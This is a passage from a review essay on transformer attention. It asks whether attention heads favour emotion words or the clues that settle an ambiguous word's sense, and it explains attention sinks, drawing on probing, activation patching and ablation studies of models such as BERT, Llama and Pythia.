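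Two of the three researchers tested tracing a year later in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021). They fine-tuned BERT on four sentiment datasets and compared tracing with three methods that use gradients or pass relevance back through the whole network. For each method, they deleted words from correctly classified texts, starting with the highest-scoring words, and measured how fast accuracy fell. With tracing, accuracy fell about as slowly as when they deleted words at random, while it fell faster with the other three methods. Wu and Ong concluded that tracing may not be effective at finding the words that matter.

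This weakens the claim that attention shows influence more than it weakens the claim that emotional words get extra attention. On the film reviews, the five words with the highest average traced scores in BERT were "repetitive", "in", "disturbing", "lacks" and "stupid", and all but "in" clearly express a judgement. BERT could have attended to such words more than to others even if its predictions depended on many words at once, or on information that had reached the final layers by other routes.

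We can learn little from this about general language models. Training rewards a sentiment model for giving weight to words that reveal sentiment, so we would expect it to give extra attention to "painful". BERT started as a general model, but Wu and Ong fine-tuned it for sentiment before they measured anything. Training a model only to predict the next word does not reward it in the same way for favouring emotional words over others, such as names or numbers.

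### General models that name an emotion

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied ten instruction-tuned models, which are language models with extra training in following requests. The models came from five families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers used 6,800 short descriptions in which people recalled an event that had made them feel a certain emotion. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled "pride".

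Each prompt gave two solved examples, "joy" for the birth of a child and "sadness" for the death of a dog, followed by a new description and the word "Answer:". The model had to choose among 13 labels. The models matched the writer's own label in roughly 40% of cases or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for guessing. For each model, Tak and colleagues kept only the descriptions it had labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it probably favours descriptions whose emotion is easy to recognise.

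They first trained linear probes to read the emotion from the vectors at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at about layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the early layers, a probe with one hidden layer did considerably better than the linear one, so these layers already contain some information about the emotion that the linear probe can't read.

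Then they used activation patching between descriptions with different emotions. They patched only the last token, across five neighbouring layers at a time, and counted how often the answer changed to the emotion of the description that supplied the activation. They tested the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream separately. Patching the residual stream had no effect in the early layers, but from the middle layers onward it usually transferred the emotion. This is partly inevitable, because the residual stream near the top contains everything the model is about to use for its answer. The attention results are more informative, because patching those outputs transferred the emotion only in a limited range of middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B). Patching the feed-forward outputs transferred it in slightly later layers.

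Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers moves emotional information from the rest of the text to the last token, where the feed-forward parts process it further. Two more experiments fit this account. Zeroing the 1B model's attention output at layer 10 clearly lowered its accuracy. When they changed the task to naming the first word of the description, the attention outputs that mattered most were in the final layers, so the middle layers are not simply where this model prepares any one-word answer. The exact range of layers is less certain, because patching fewer layers at once worked less often, although the effect still peaked at layer 10.

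These experiments show that attention *outputs* carry the emotion. But patching an output replaces weights and value vectors together, so the weights could still be the same for "joyful" and "painful" descriptions. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranks heads by how much an emotion weakens when each head is set to zero, so it has the same limitation.

Tak and colleagues recorded the three tokens that got the most attention from the last token in each layer, and combined the results over the whole dataset. They did this only for Llama 3.2 1B. In the early layers, the last token mostly attended to tokens that serve the structure of the prompt. From layer 9 until the last few layers, it attended to emotionally important words in the description. In the last few layers, it mostly attended to itself.

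Patching also begins to work at layer 9, so the two results may be related. But Tak and colleagues did not use a lexicon to identify emotionally important words, and they did not compare how often these words were among the most attended tokens with a base rate. People who describe an emotional event use many emotional words, so some would appear among those tokens even if attention fell on content words at random.

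A second problem is that attention maps show the last token still attending to emotional words well after layer 10, even though removing the attention outputs in those later layers makes little difference to the answer. Someone who saw the right words highlighted in a map from layer 12 could easily conclude that the model was using them at that point, when its answer was already set.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, repeated the main probing and patching experiments on six models and compared two sets of texts. One had 80 texts with explicit emotion words such as "devastated", and the other had 96 short scenes that conveyed emotion only through the situation, such as grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. In all six models, a probe could separate these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, although hardly any contained a word from standard emotion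 lists. Identifying which of eight emotions a text expressed was slightly harder without emotion words, especially for the smallest models.

Keeman then looked at attention from the last token. The largest weights went to the start-of-text token, punctuation, the word "emotions" in the question, and "joy" and "sadness", which were the answers to the solved examples in the prompt, not words from the text under test. The ranking was the same for both sets of texts. A prompt that asks about emotions contains emotion words of its own, which is a good reason for caution about any list of highly attended words.

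Keeman concludes that the models do not attend more to emotion words when the text contains them. This conclusion may be too strong, since the largest weights can hide smaller differences. A head-by-head comparison in the same paper shows that attention to emotion words differs between the two sets, mainly in the middle and later layers. But one set contains emotion words and the other almost none, so the share of attention going to these words would differ even if a head treated them like any others.

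Setting the attention output of layer 9 to zero in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on texts without them. So attention in the middle of this small model matters more when a text has no emotion words, presumably because the model has to combine several ordinary words, such as "plate", "untouched" and "urn". Larger models depended much less on any single attention layer.

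### Comparisons with other words in the same text

What Tak and colleagues' attention maps lack is a comparison with the other words in the same text. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, provide one for three general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used a lexicon to mark the emotion words in each turn of a conversation. For each head, they took the 30% of content words that got the most attention at the point where the model names an emotion, and computed

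$$r=\frac{\text{share of emotion words among the most attended content words}}{\text{share of emotion words among all content words in the turn}}$$

If a turn has ten content words and two are emotional, the base rate is 20%. The head's top 30% is three words. If one of those is emotional, the share is 33% and the ratio is 1.67. The ratio would average 1 for a head whose attention was unrelated to emotional meaning and to anything correlated with it.

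Tang and colleagues compared randomly chosen heads with a small set selected by activation patching, using sentence pairs such as one about a "delicious" cake and one about a "rotten" cake. They selected heads whose outputs helped restore the original emotion and that gave a large share of their attention and value vectors to content words.

| Heads | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
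| Selected by patching | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Random, late layers | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Random, middle layers | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Random, early layers | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

All twelve ratios are above 1, including those for random heads in the early layers. With a base rate of 20%, a ratio of 1.37 would mean that about 27% of the most attended content words were emotional. In every model, the ratio is higher for the selected heads than for random heads. The selection did not guarantee this, because it was based on attention to content words in general, not emotion words.

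Measuring each word against its own turn removes the problem of text length, but leaving out many function words removes only part of the problem with word type. Tang and colleagues describe a filter that removes punctuation, pronouns, question words and prepositions, but they do not mention articles or auxiliary verbs. If "the" and "was" still count as content words, emotion words would outscore them for reasons unrelated to emotion. The ratio also does not adjust for frequency or for position within the turn. Either could explain why even random heads score above 1, but would not be enough to explain why the selected heads score higher still.

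Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, report a larger difference. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 200 replies to people describing emotional situations, and measured attention while it wrote. Emotion-related tokens in the person's message got 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other tokens in the message, with a peak at layer 13 of 28. But the message as a whole got only 5.8% of the attention. The first token got 34.8%, and the instructions and formatting around the message got 44.7%.

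The 1.89 figure does not specifically measure attention to emotion words, because Bollepally and colleagues counted any token as emotion-related if its vector at layer 11 pointed at least slightly in the direction of the emotion in question (a cosine similarity of 0.10 or more). By that layer, each vector also contains information from earlier words, so a pronoun or comma after an emotional phrase could qualify. Language models sometimes store sentiment at commas. Later tokens also have more context and are closer to the reply, which could raise both their similarity to the emotion and the attention they get. Bollepally and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

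I think emotion words probably get somewhat more attention than other content words in general models, and Tang and colleagues' ratios are the best evidence of this. But the prompts in all these experiments directed the model towards emotion. Tang and colleagues measured attention when the model named an emotion, and Bollepally and colleagues asked their model to rate how emotional the person's situation was. The results therefore don't show that "painful" would get extra attention if the question were about something else.

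### The emotional tone of a whole passage

In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) gave models passages with different emotional tones and asked factual questions about them, such as why horses without shoes could not chase guanacos (the plains were too stony). Their dataset, AURA-QA, has 14,400 questions about passages from old books, with 1,600 for each of nine labels: six basic emotions, excitement, sarcasm and neutral. Without extra training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 48% of the questions on neutral passages and 31% of those on angry ones.

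To find out whether attention had something to do with this, Reichman and colleagues described each passage by a set of summary features. Some measure how far attention reaches across the text, others how evenly it is spread, how much it changes from layer to layer, or how similar the heads are. They averaged each feature over the layers, which left one list of numbers per example. From these numbers, a classifier predicted the emotional label with 86% accuracy. Another predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUC of 0.75. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

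These figures may look like much stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.37, but they concern whole texts and do not tell us which words got the attention. One of the features is entropy, which measures how evenly a position spreads its attention:

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

In our earlier example, "ending" gave weights of 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.57 to "The", "ending", "was" and "painful". The entropy of these weights is 1.13, and it would stay the same if "The" and "painful" swapped weights. A classifier could therefore recognise sad passages by how spread out the attention is, even if no head ever favoured a sad word.

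The shape may also depend on things other than emotion, most obviously length. Neutral passages in AURA-QA average 177 words, compared with 44 to 77 for the other labels. Entropy tends to rise with length. For example, attention spread evenly over 177 tokens has an entropy of 5.2, compared with 3.9 for 50 tokens. Measures of distance can also reach higher values in longer passages. A classifier could therefore identify most neutral passages from length alone. Since the model also did best on neutral passages, length could help to predict correct answers too.

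Topic and style are just as hard to rule out, because these are natural passages rather than minimal pairs. Frightening passages will often describe danger and sad ones loss, in different vocabulary and perhaps by different authors. The labels came from an automatic classifier, and Reichman and colleagues kept a passage only if three language models agreed with its label. In the cases they checked, the models' majority verdict matched the human majority 58% of the time. Sarcasm is the most doubtful label. The three models were unanimous on it 94% of the time, but three human readers were unanimous only 25% of the time, and the classifier's training examples of sarcasm came from a single source. The attention features for sarcasm differed so much from the rest that Reichman and colleagues left it out of their main chart. Sarcastic writing may really be different, or the passages the classifier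 labelled sarcastic may be unusual in some other way.

The 86% is difficult to interpret. Reichman and colleagues also report a macro-F1 score, which gives all labels equal importance, of 0.75. The two figures would normally be close in a balanced dataset, so the gap suggests that some emotions were more common than others and that the classifier did better on the common ones. They tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on four fifths of the examples and predicting the remaining fifth. They kept the proportions of the emotions equal in each part, but do not mention keeping questions about the same passage together. If a passage appeared in both parts, the classifier could have recognised the passage instead of its emotion.

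The best single predictor of correct answers was how narrowly attention *from* the words of the answer was concentrated, with an AUC of 0.74. Adding all the other features raised the AUC only to 0.75. The link between attention and accuracy therefore seems to depend mostly on how the model handles the answer and may have little to do with emotional tone.

A better test would keep the content of a passage the same and change only its tone. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) did something similar with activation patching. With the topic held constant, switching from good to bad news produced effects of opposite sign, which a model that only detected the topic would not show. Reichman and colleagues already have suitable material, because they used a model to rewrite passages in different emotional tones for their training experiments. If the attention features still identified the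 emotion when comparing rewrites of the same passage that were similar in length, neither topic nor length could explain the result. Reichman and colleagues could also record which words gained attention in each rewrite, to test whether emotion words stand out when the question is not about emotion.

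## Does attention follow the clue that settles which sense a word has?

Emotion words may differ from neutral words in frequency, length or grammar as well as in meaning. Ambiguous words allow a cleaner test because the same word can be compared in two senses. "Lamb" is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb", but its embedding is the same in both. The adjective before it is the only clue that settles which sense it has.

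The test is especially easy to interpret in a GPT-style model, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Everything before the clue is identical in the two sentences, and only attention moves information between positions. If the clue comes directly before "lamb" and the model's final vectors for "lamb" differ between the sentences, the difference must have come from "lamb" attending to the clue. Some heads must move this information, but they may not be the ones with the largest attention weights.

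In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched for attention heads that attend to the clue, tested them on altered sentences, and then disabled them to see whether the model got worse at telling the senses apart.

### How well a model separates two senses

The sentences come from *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), a dataset of 112 ambiguous English words. Each word appears in four short sentences, two for each sense, and usually only one word differs between them. The sentences for "bat" are "He saw a fruit bat" and the same sentence with "furry", "wooden" or "baseball" in place of "fruit". Each set of four sentences makes six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses.

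Trott and Bergen asked 77 students to rate how related two uses of a word were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median rating was 4 when both uses had the same sense. When the senses differed, it was 0 if the meanings were unrelated, like the two kinds of bat, and 2 if they were related, like the two kinds of lamb. On average, each student's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the mean ratings of the others.

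Rivière and Trott ran these sentences through Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, so researchers can see when an ability appears. Pythia models can't attend to later words, and the clue to a verb's sense comes after the verb ("broke the promise"). Rivière and Trott therefore left out the verbs and used only the 84 nouns, which make 504 sentence pairs.

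For each pair, they compared the target word's two vectors, *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub>, and used the distance between them to predict the average human rating:

$$d=1-\frac{x_A\cdot x_B}{\lVert x_A\rVert\,\lVert x_B\rVert},\qquad \text{rating}=b_0+b_1 d$$

Their measure of disambiguation is *R*², the share of the variation in ratings that this line explains. At the end of training, it was 0.15 for Pythia-14M, 0.52 for Pythia-410M and 0.60 for the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The human benchmark was 0.64. Rivière and Trott studied in detail the heads of the 14M model, which has 24, and the 410M model, which has 384.

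This measure is less reliable in late layers, where a small distance doesn't mean that the model has confused the senses. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra measured the same kind of distance in three models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters (*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, 2026). In all three, the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers. Over the same layers, the model's next-word predictions kept moving further apart.

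### Heads that learn to attend to the clue

Rivière and Trott measured the average weight that each head gave from the target word to the clue at many points in training. They looked for heads whose weight rose along with *R*². In the 14M model, both rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when training was less than 2% complete. Heads 3.1 and 3.2 (the first and second heads in layer 3) stood out. Head 3.2 ended with an average weight of 0.76 on the clue, the highest in the model. If it had spread its attention evenly over a five-token sentence, the clue would have received 0.20. In the 410M model, many heads attended strongly to the clue, mostly in layers 1 to 4.

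The fact that an attention weight and *R*² rise together is only weak evidence that one causes the other. Changes in some heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in *R*² over training, but the logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85%. Almost anything a model learns gradually would therefore appear to predict disambiguation.

In another test, Rivière and Trott compared the probabilities the 14M model gave to phrases such as "wooden beam" and to their reversals, such as "beam wooden". The preference for the correct order also jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and it predicted *R*² better than the training step did. This suggests that the heads may have learned to link nouns with their adjectives, which would help with ambiguous nouns even if the heads weren't specialized for ambiguity.

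Rivière and Trott repeated the search on nine training runs of Pythia-14M with different random seeds and got similar results. Attention to the clue always rose at about the same point in training, but the head that attended most to it was in layer 3 in roughly half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. They did not repeat the later tests on these runs, so it is unknown whether the heads in the other runs behave like 3.1 and 3.2.

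We can't tell which sense the model has settled on even from a weight of 0.76 on the clue, because either "marinated" or "friendly" could receive that weight, just as either "painful" or "joyful" could receive 0.57.

### Moving the clue and changing its grammar

In the original sentences, the clue always comes directly before the target, so a head that attends to the previous word everywhere would get a high score without responding to the clue. To check for this, Rivière and Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token in general and subtracted it from its attention to the clue. At the end of training, only one of the 14M model's two candidate heads, head 3.2, still gave significantly more attention to the clue than to the previous token in general. In the 410M model, 11 heads did.

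They then inserted a nearly meaningless phrase between the clue and the target, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.2 failed this test because most of its attention went to "of", the word now in front of the target. Only head 3.1 kept attending to the clue. Several heads in the 410M model also did, in both the first layer and later ones.

The last test used clues of other kinds. In "He polished the case" and "He filed the case", the clue is a verb, and in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken", it is a noun. The 14M model used almost entirely different heads for verbs and nouns, mostly in layer 6, and neither group overlapped much with the original candidates. No head in this model followed the clue in all its forms. Some heads in the 410M model came much closer. Head 1.14 passed all three tests, and heads 4.7 and 6.10 attended to clues of every part of speech.

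Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model has room for more abstract functions. But head 1.14 is in the first layer, where queries and keys come from embeddings that no context has changed yet. No earlier layer has determined that "polished" settles the meaning of "case", so the head can respond only to the words themselves and their positions. A head that gives more attention to content words than to function words could pass the same tests, since these short sentences contain few content words apart from the clue and the target.

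The obvious control is to test the same heads on an unambiguous noun. If a head attends to "marinated" as strongly in "marinated pork" as it does with an ambiguous noun, it links words with their modifiers in general. Rivière and Trott name whether the heads do this as an open question. I expect many of them do, because a model has to combine a noun with its adjective whether or not the noun is ambiguous.

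### Disabling the heads' attention

Rivière and Trott tested whether the heads matter by ablating their query and key matrices at each saved point in training. In one version, they set both matrices to zero. This makes a head's logits equal (leaving aside any bias terms), so it spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. The head still uses its value vectors, so the method tests the attention pattern more directly than removing the head's whole output would. In another version, they restored the matrices from the first step of training, before the head had learned anything useful.

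In the 14M model, they ablated heads 3.1 and 3.2, separately and together, and used the other two heads in layer 3 as controls. In the 410M model, they chose the six heads with the best combined score on the search and the stress tests, and paired each with a lower-scoring control head from the same layer. The table shows how much more *R*² fell after ablating the chosen heads than after ablating the controls. The percentages give the loss relative to the intact model's *R*².

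| Ablation | Pythia-14M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices set to zero | 0.03 (21 percentage points) | 0.001 (0.7 points) |
| Matrices from step 1 | 0.05 (33 points) | 0.001 (0.4 points) |

The effect in the 14M model is substantial, and its timing fits what the search found. Ablating head 3.1 did more harm early in training, and ablating head 3.2 did more harm later, as if the second head had taken over from the first. Still, even the intact model was poor at this task, with an *R*² of only 0.15.

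The effect is tiny in the 410M model, which separates the senses far better. The effect was strongest in the first twelve layers. In layer 24, where *R*² is highest, ablating the chosen heads did no more harm than ablating the controls.

### Redundant or irrelevant?

Rivière and Trott favour redundancy as the explanation. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so others could do the same job when one fails. This fits the location of the six chosen heads, which are all in the first six layers, because later heads could make up for the loss by attending to the clue again.

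But the six heads may be unimportant for these sentences. Rivière and Trott chose them partly because they attended to clues that were further away or a different part of speech. They could measure the damage only on the original sentences, because they had no human ratings for the altered ones. When the clue is right next to the target, a head that always attends to the previous word can supply it just as well.

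The ablation also leaves some of the clue's information in place. In a five-token sentence, a head with even attention gives the clue a weight of 0.20, so it still passes on part of the clue's value vector. The hundreds of other heads may contribute small amounts too. The model might therefore separate the senses well without any head that specialises in finding clues.

Attention to the clue must matter overall, since information about the sense has no other way to reach the target. Redundancy among the heads seems more likely to explain the small effect, but these results don't establish it. A better test would block attention from the target to the clue in increasingly large groups of heads, starting with the six. If these heads can replace each other, blocking them together should do much more damage than the sum of blocking each one alone. If they are irrelevant, blocking all six should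 do no more damage than blocking six other heads.

Translation provides a similar case. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied words that a model can translate correctly only with a clue from the context, such as pronouns whose German form depends on an earlier noun. They tested four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In EuroLLM 1.7B, one head in layer 24 attended strongly to the clue that settles how to translate certain auxiliary verbs. The researchers fixed this head's weight on the clue at eleven values from 0.01 to 0.99, and none of them significantly changed translation accuracy.

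Maka and colleagues also suspect redundancy, but they too changed one head at a time. Changing other heads did affect accuracy. Forcing one in layer 19 to give 0.99 of its attention to the clue raised accuracy on German pronouns from 83.1% to 86.0%. How much attention a head usually gave the clue was a poor guide to whether forcing its attention there would raise accuracy.

### Translation models that attend to the ambiguous word itself

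An earlier study, *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2018), seemed to show that attention does not follow the clue. The researchers trained models to translate German into English and tested them on ambiguous nouns such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a queue. The transformer attended more to the noun itself when the noun was ambiguous, although the researchers had expected it to attend more to the surrounding words. The average weight on the noun was 0.74 for ambiguous nouns, 0.69 for all nouns and 0.57 for all words. An older type of network, with recurrent layers and a single attention layer, showed almost no difference between ambiguous nouns and nouns in general (0.63 and 0.62).

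These weights come from a different kind of attention than Pythia's. A translation model of this type has an encoder, which processes the German sentence, and a decoder, which writes the English one. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre measured attention from the decoder to the encoder's final vectors. To explain their result, they suggest that the encoder has already added the context to the noun's vector, so the decoder can get the right sense from that position alone. In support of this, they found that translations were more often correct when the weight on the ambiguous noun was higher.

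Tang, Sennrich and Nivre conclude that attention is not the main way these models use context to choose a sense. For the transformer, this conclusion holds only for attention between decoder and encoder. They did not examine the attention heads within the encoder, and only those heads could have moved information from the clue to the noun. Their result is therefore compatible with what Rivière and Trott found in Pythia.

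The figure of 0.74 is the highest weight that any of the eight heads gave to the noun in each layer, averaged over the layers. Other heads could have attended to the clue at the same time, so the context was not limited to the remaining 0.26. The context did receive attention in the last layers. When the model translated "Stelle" as "job" rather than "place", the final layer also attended to the German words for "guarantees" and "people", which help to settle the meaning.

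Newer models also seem to store the sense in the ambiguous word's vector. Scott and colleagues swapped this vector between two contexts and checked the ten most likely next words. After a swap in the middle layers, between 56% and 79% of these words matched the context the vector came from, depending on the model and on whether the word's two senses were related. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% did, though a high figure is partly inevitable so close to the output.

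Parts of a model other than attention may also adapt to ambiguity. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small GPT-2 models on texts in which each invented word replaced two unrelated words. "Structalade", for example, replaced both "structure" and "marmalade". The models separated the two senses in their middle layers. As the number of invented words grew, the feed-forward weights, which attention maps don't show, changed in a regular way, although this was significant for only one of the two collections of text.

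### Heads that link words with related meanings

Researchers have also found heads that follow more general relations in meaning than the one between a clue and its target. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found two heads that gave extra weight to links between a word that describes a situation and the words for its participants. The study left out linked words less than two tokens apart, so a habit of attending to neighbouring words can't explain the result. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) reports 5 to 15 heads for each of seven relations, including "part of" and "used for". *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes "relating heads", whose attention patterns follow whichever semantic relation a task requires.

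None of this explains why a head attends to one word and not another. A high weight between "apple" and "fruit" might come from their meanings, but it could also come from their positions or from how often they occur together. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to separate these causes inside the queries and keys. They collect many queries *q*, each with one key that matches it in the feature of interest, *k*<sup>+</sup>, and one that doesn't, *k*<sup>−</sup>. Everything else about the two keys is meant to be the same. They then compute

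$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all examples. Whatever the two kinds of key share cancels out. A standard matrix decomposition of the remainder then gives the few directions in which a match between query and key raises the attention logit.

They first checked the method on small attention heads they had trained on artificial data with known features. Swapping the parts of two keys that lay along the directions they had found moved all of the attention from one position to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they then applied the method to "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, and found directions that encode the categories.

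This is good evidence that some attention weights depend on meaning, but it also shows why we can't tell from the weights alone when they do. Suppose "apple" gets a logit of 2.0 for a query that represents fruit, with 1.5 from the match in category and 0.5 from its position. Another word could get 2.0 from its position alone, and an attention map would show the same weight for both. Lee and colleagues can tell such cases apart because they examine the queries and keys, but they have to choose in advance which feature to look for, and the model may not represent meaning with the same features.

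A head that follows a relation may also process meaning mostly through its value vectors. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traced how a model with very few active attention links finds the opposite of "large". The queries and keys responded to features for "large" and "opposite", and a few heads carried information from one position to a later one. The value vectors and output matrices of the same heads then turned the representation of "large" into that of "small". The attention weights show where the information came from, but not that the heads reversed its meaning.

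Such relations are not especially easy to detect in attention outputs either. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes to recognise relations such as synonymy and antonymy at different points in a model. Overall, the probes worked best on the full residual stream. Attention outputs had an advantage mainly for hyponymy, the relation of "dog" to "animal", and only in Pythia and GPT-2, not in the larger Llama 3.1.

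## Why do words with little meaning receive so much attention?

Much of the attention in a language model goes to tokens with almost no meaning, even though heads that link a noun to its clue or an emotion to its word are easy to find. In the model that Bollepally and colleagues studied, the first token got six times as much attention as the whole message. Tokens like this are called attention sinks, and they leave less attention for every other word.

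Suppose the worked example, "The ending was painful", begins with a start token, and the query of "ending" and the start token's key give a logit of 4.0. The exponential of 4.0 is 54.60, and the exponentials of the other four logits add up to only 12.98.

| Token | Logit | Weight without the start token | Weight with the start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 4.0 | – | 0.81 |
| The | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
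| ending | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| painful | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The weight on "painful" falls from 0.57 to 0.11, although the word's logit and value vector have not changed. "Painful" still gets 2.7 times as much attention as "The".

### From separators to first tokens

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) described the pattern in BERT, which marks the end of each stretch of text with a separator token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to separators. If the heads had spread their attention evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators would have received 1/64 of it.

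Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. They noticed that heads with a specific function attended to the separator wherever that function did not apply. They also estimated from gradients that more or less attention to the separator would barely change BERT's output. The separators seem unlikely to be collecting a summary of their text for other heads to read, because over 90% of their own attention went to themselves and each other.

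Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-style models and named it the "attention sink". They wanted to run models on very long texts without storing every token's keys and values. The obvious method was to keep only those of the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens this way, keeping the last 1,024, its perplexity was 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered it to 5.40.

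The opening words of a book can hardly matter much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing the first four tokens with line breaks, and the perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needed some tokens in those positions, but their content made little difference.

The worked example shows why deleting a sink does so much damage. Without the start token, the weights on the other four tokens all become 5.2 times as large. If the start token was adding almost nothing to the head's output, that output also becomes about five times as large, and later layers have never received outputs of that size. The damage is smaller in some models. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 in a similar test.

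### Attention has to go somewhere

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks, the tokens that receive heavy attention despite having little meaning, to the softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weights must still add up to 1, so the head learns to place them where they do little harm. If this explanation is right, sinks should disappear when that constraint is removed.

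Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this by training small models from scratch. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token got more than 0.3 of its attention on average, which was true of 18.18% of heads with ordinary softmax attention. They then replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, a function that turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1, and did not divide by the total. The figure fell to 0.44%. When they kept the sigmoid but restored the division, it rose to 30.24%, so the division must be responsible, not the exponential. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without the division reduced the figure from 45.11% to 2.46% but made predictions slightly worse.

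In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra position with a learnable key and a value vector fixed at zero. About 73% of heads used this position as their sink, none used the first token, and the model predicted text just as well. They then replaced the zero vector with a fixed nonzero one and increased its length. At the greatest length, only 1.51% of heads still used the extra position as a sink, and 25.88% had gone back to the first token. Heads evidently learn to rely on a position that matches most queries and passes on almost nothing. In Llama 3 8B, the first token is such a position, since its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

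An earlier remedy, adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, worked less well. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model this way, it still depended on its first tokens, probably because a key of zero always gives a logit of zero, while a learnable key can give a larger one. In the worked example, a token with a zero key would take 7% of the attention, compared with 81% for the start token.

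*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in this head and the start token has the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little otherwise, when it is effectively a no-op. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that softmax models need sinks for conditional tasks like this one.

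Attention sinks don't depend on what the text means. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B a string of random tokens, 91% of its heads still had a sink on the first token, compared with 99% for ordinary text. When they repeated a single token throughout, no head had one. Identical tokens have identical vectors in this model, so nothing distinguishes the first one from the rest.

### Why the first token?

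In a GPT-style model, every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the first token a natural anchor. If all texts begin with the same start token, its vectors are the same in every text, so a head can learn one query direction that always matches that token's key.

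The sink can move if another early token is equally predictable. When Gu and colleagues trained models on texts that always had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the first token became the sink again when the fixed token was placed after about the 16th position.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how sinks form in current models. A few early feed-forward blocks give certain tokens massive activations, a handful of enormous entries in the residual-stream vector. Before each attention layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard size, which shrinks the other entries to almost nothing. The normalised vector is therefore nearly the same for every such token in every prompt, and so are the keys computed from it. Heads whose queries point towards these keys attend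 heavily to those tokens, which makes the tokens sinks.

### Why so many heads have nothing to do

The softmax explains why spare attention has to go somewhere, but not why there is so much of it. Barbero and colleagues propose that it keeps deep models from mixing their tokens too thoroughly. Each attention layer adds a weighted average of other positions' vectors to the vector at every position. After dozens of layers, the vectors could become too similar for the model to distinguish the tokens. A head that attends mostly to a nearly empty start token adds little, which slows the mixing.

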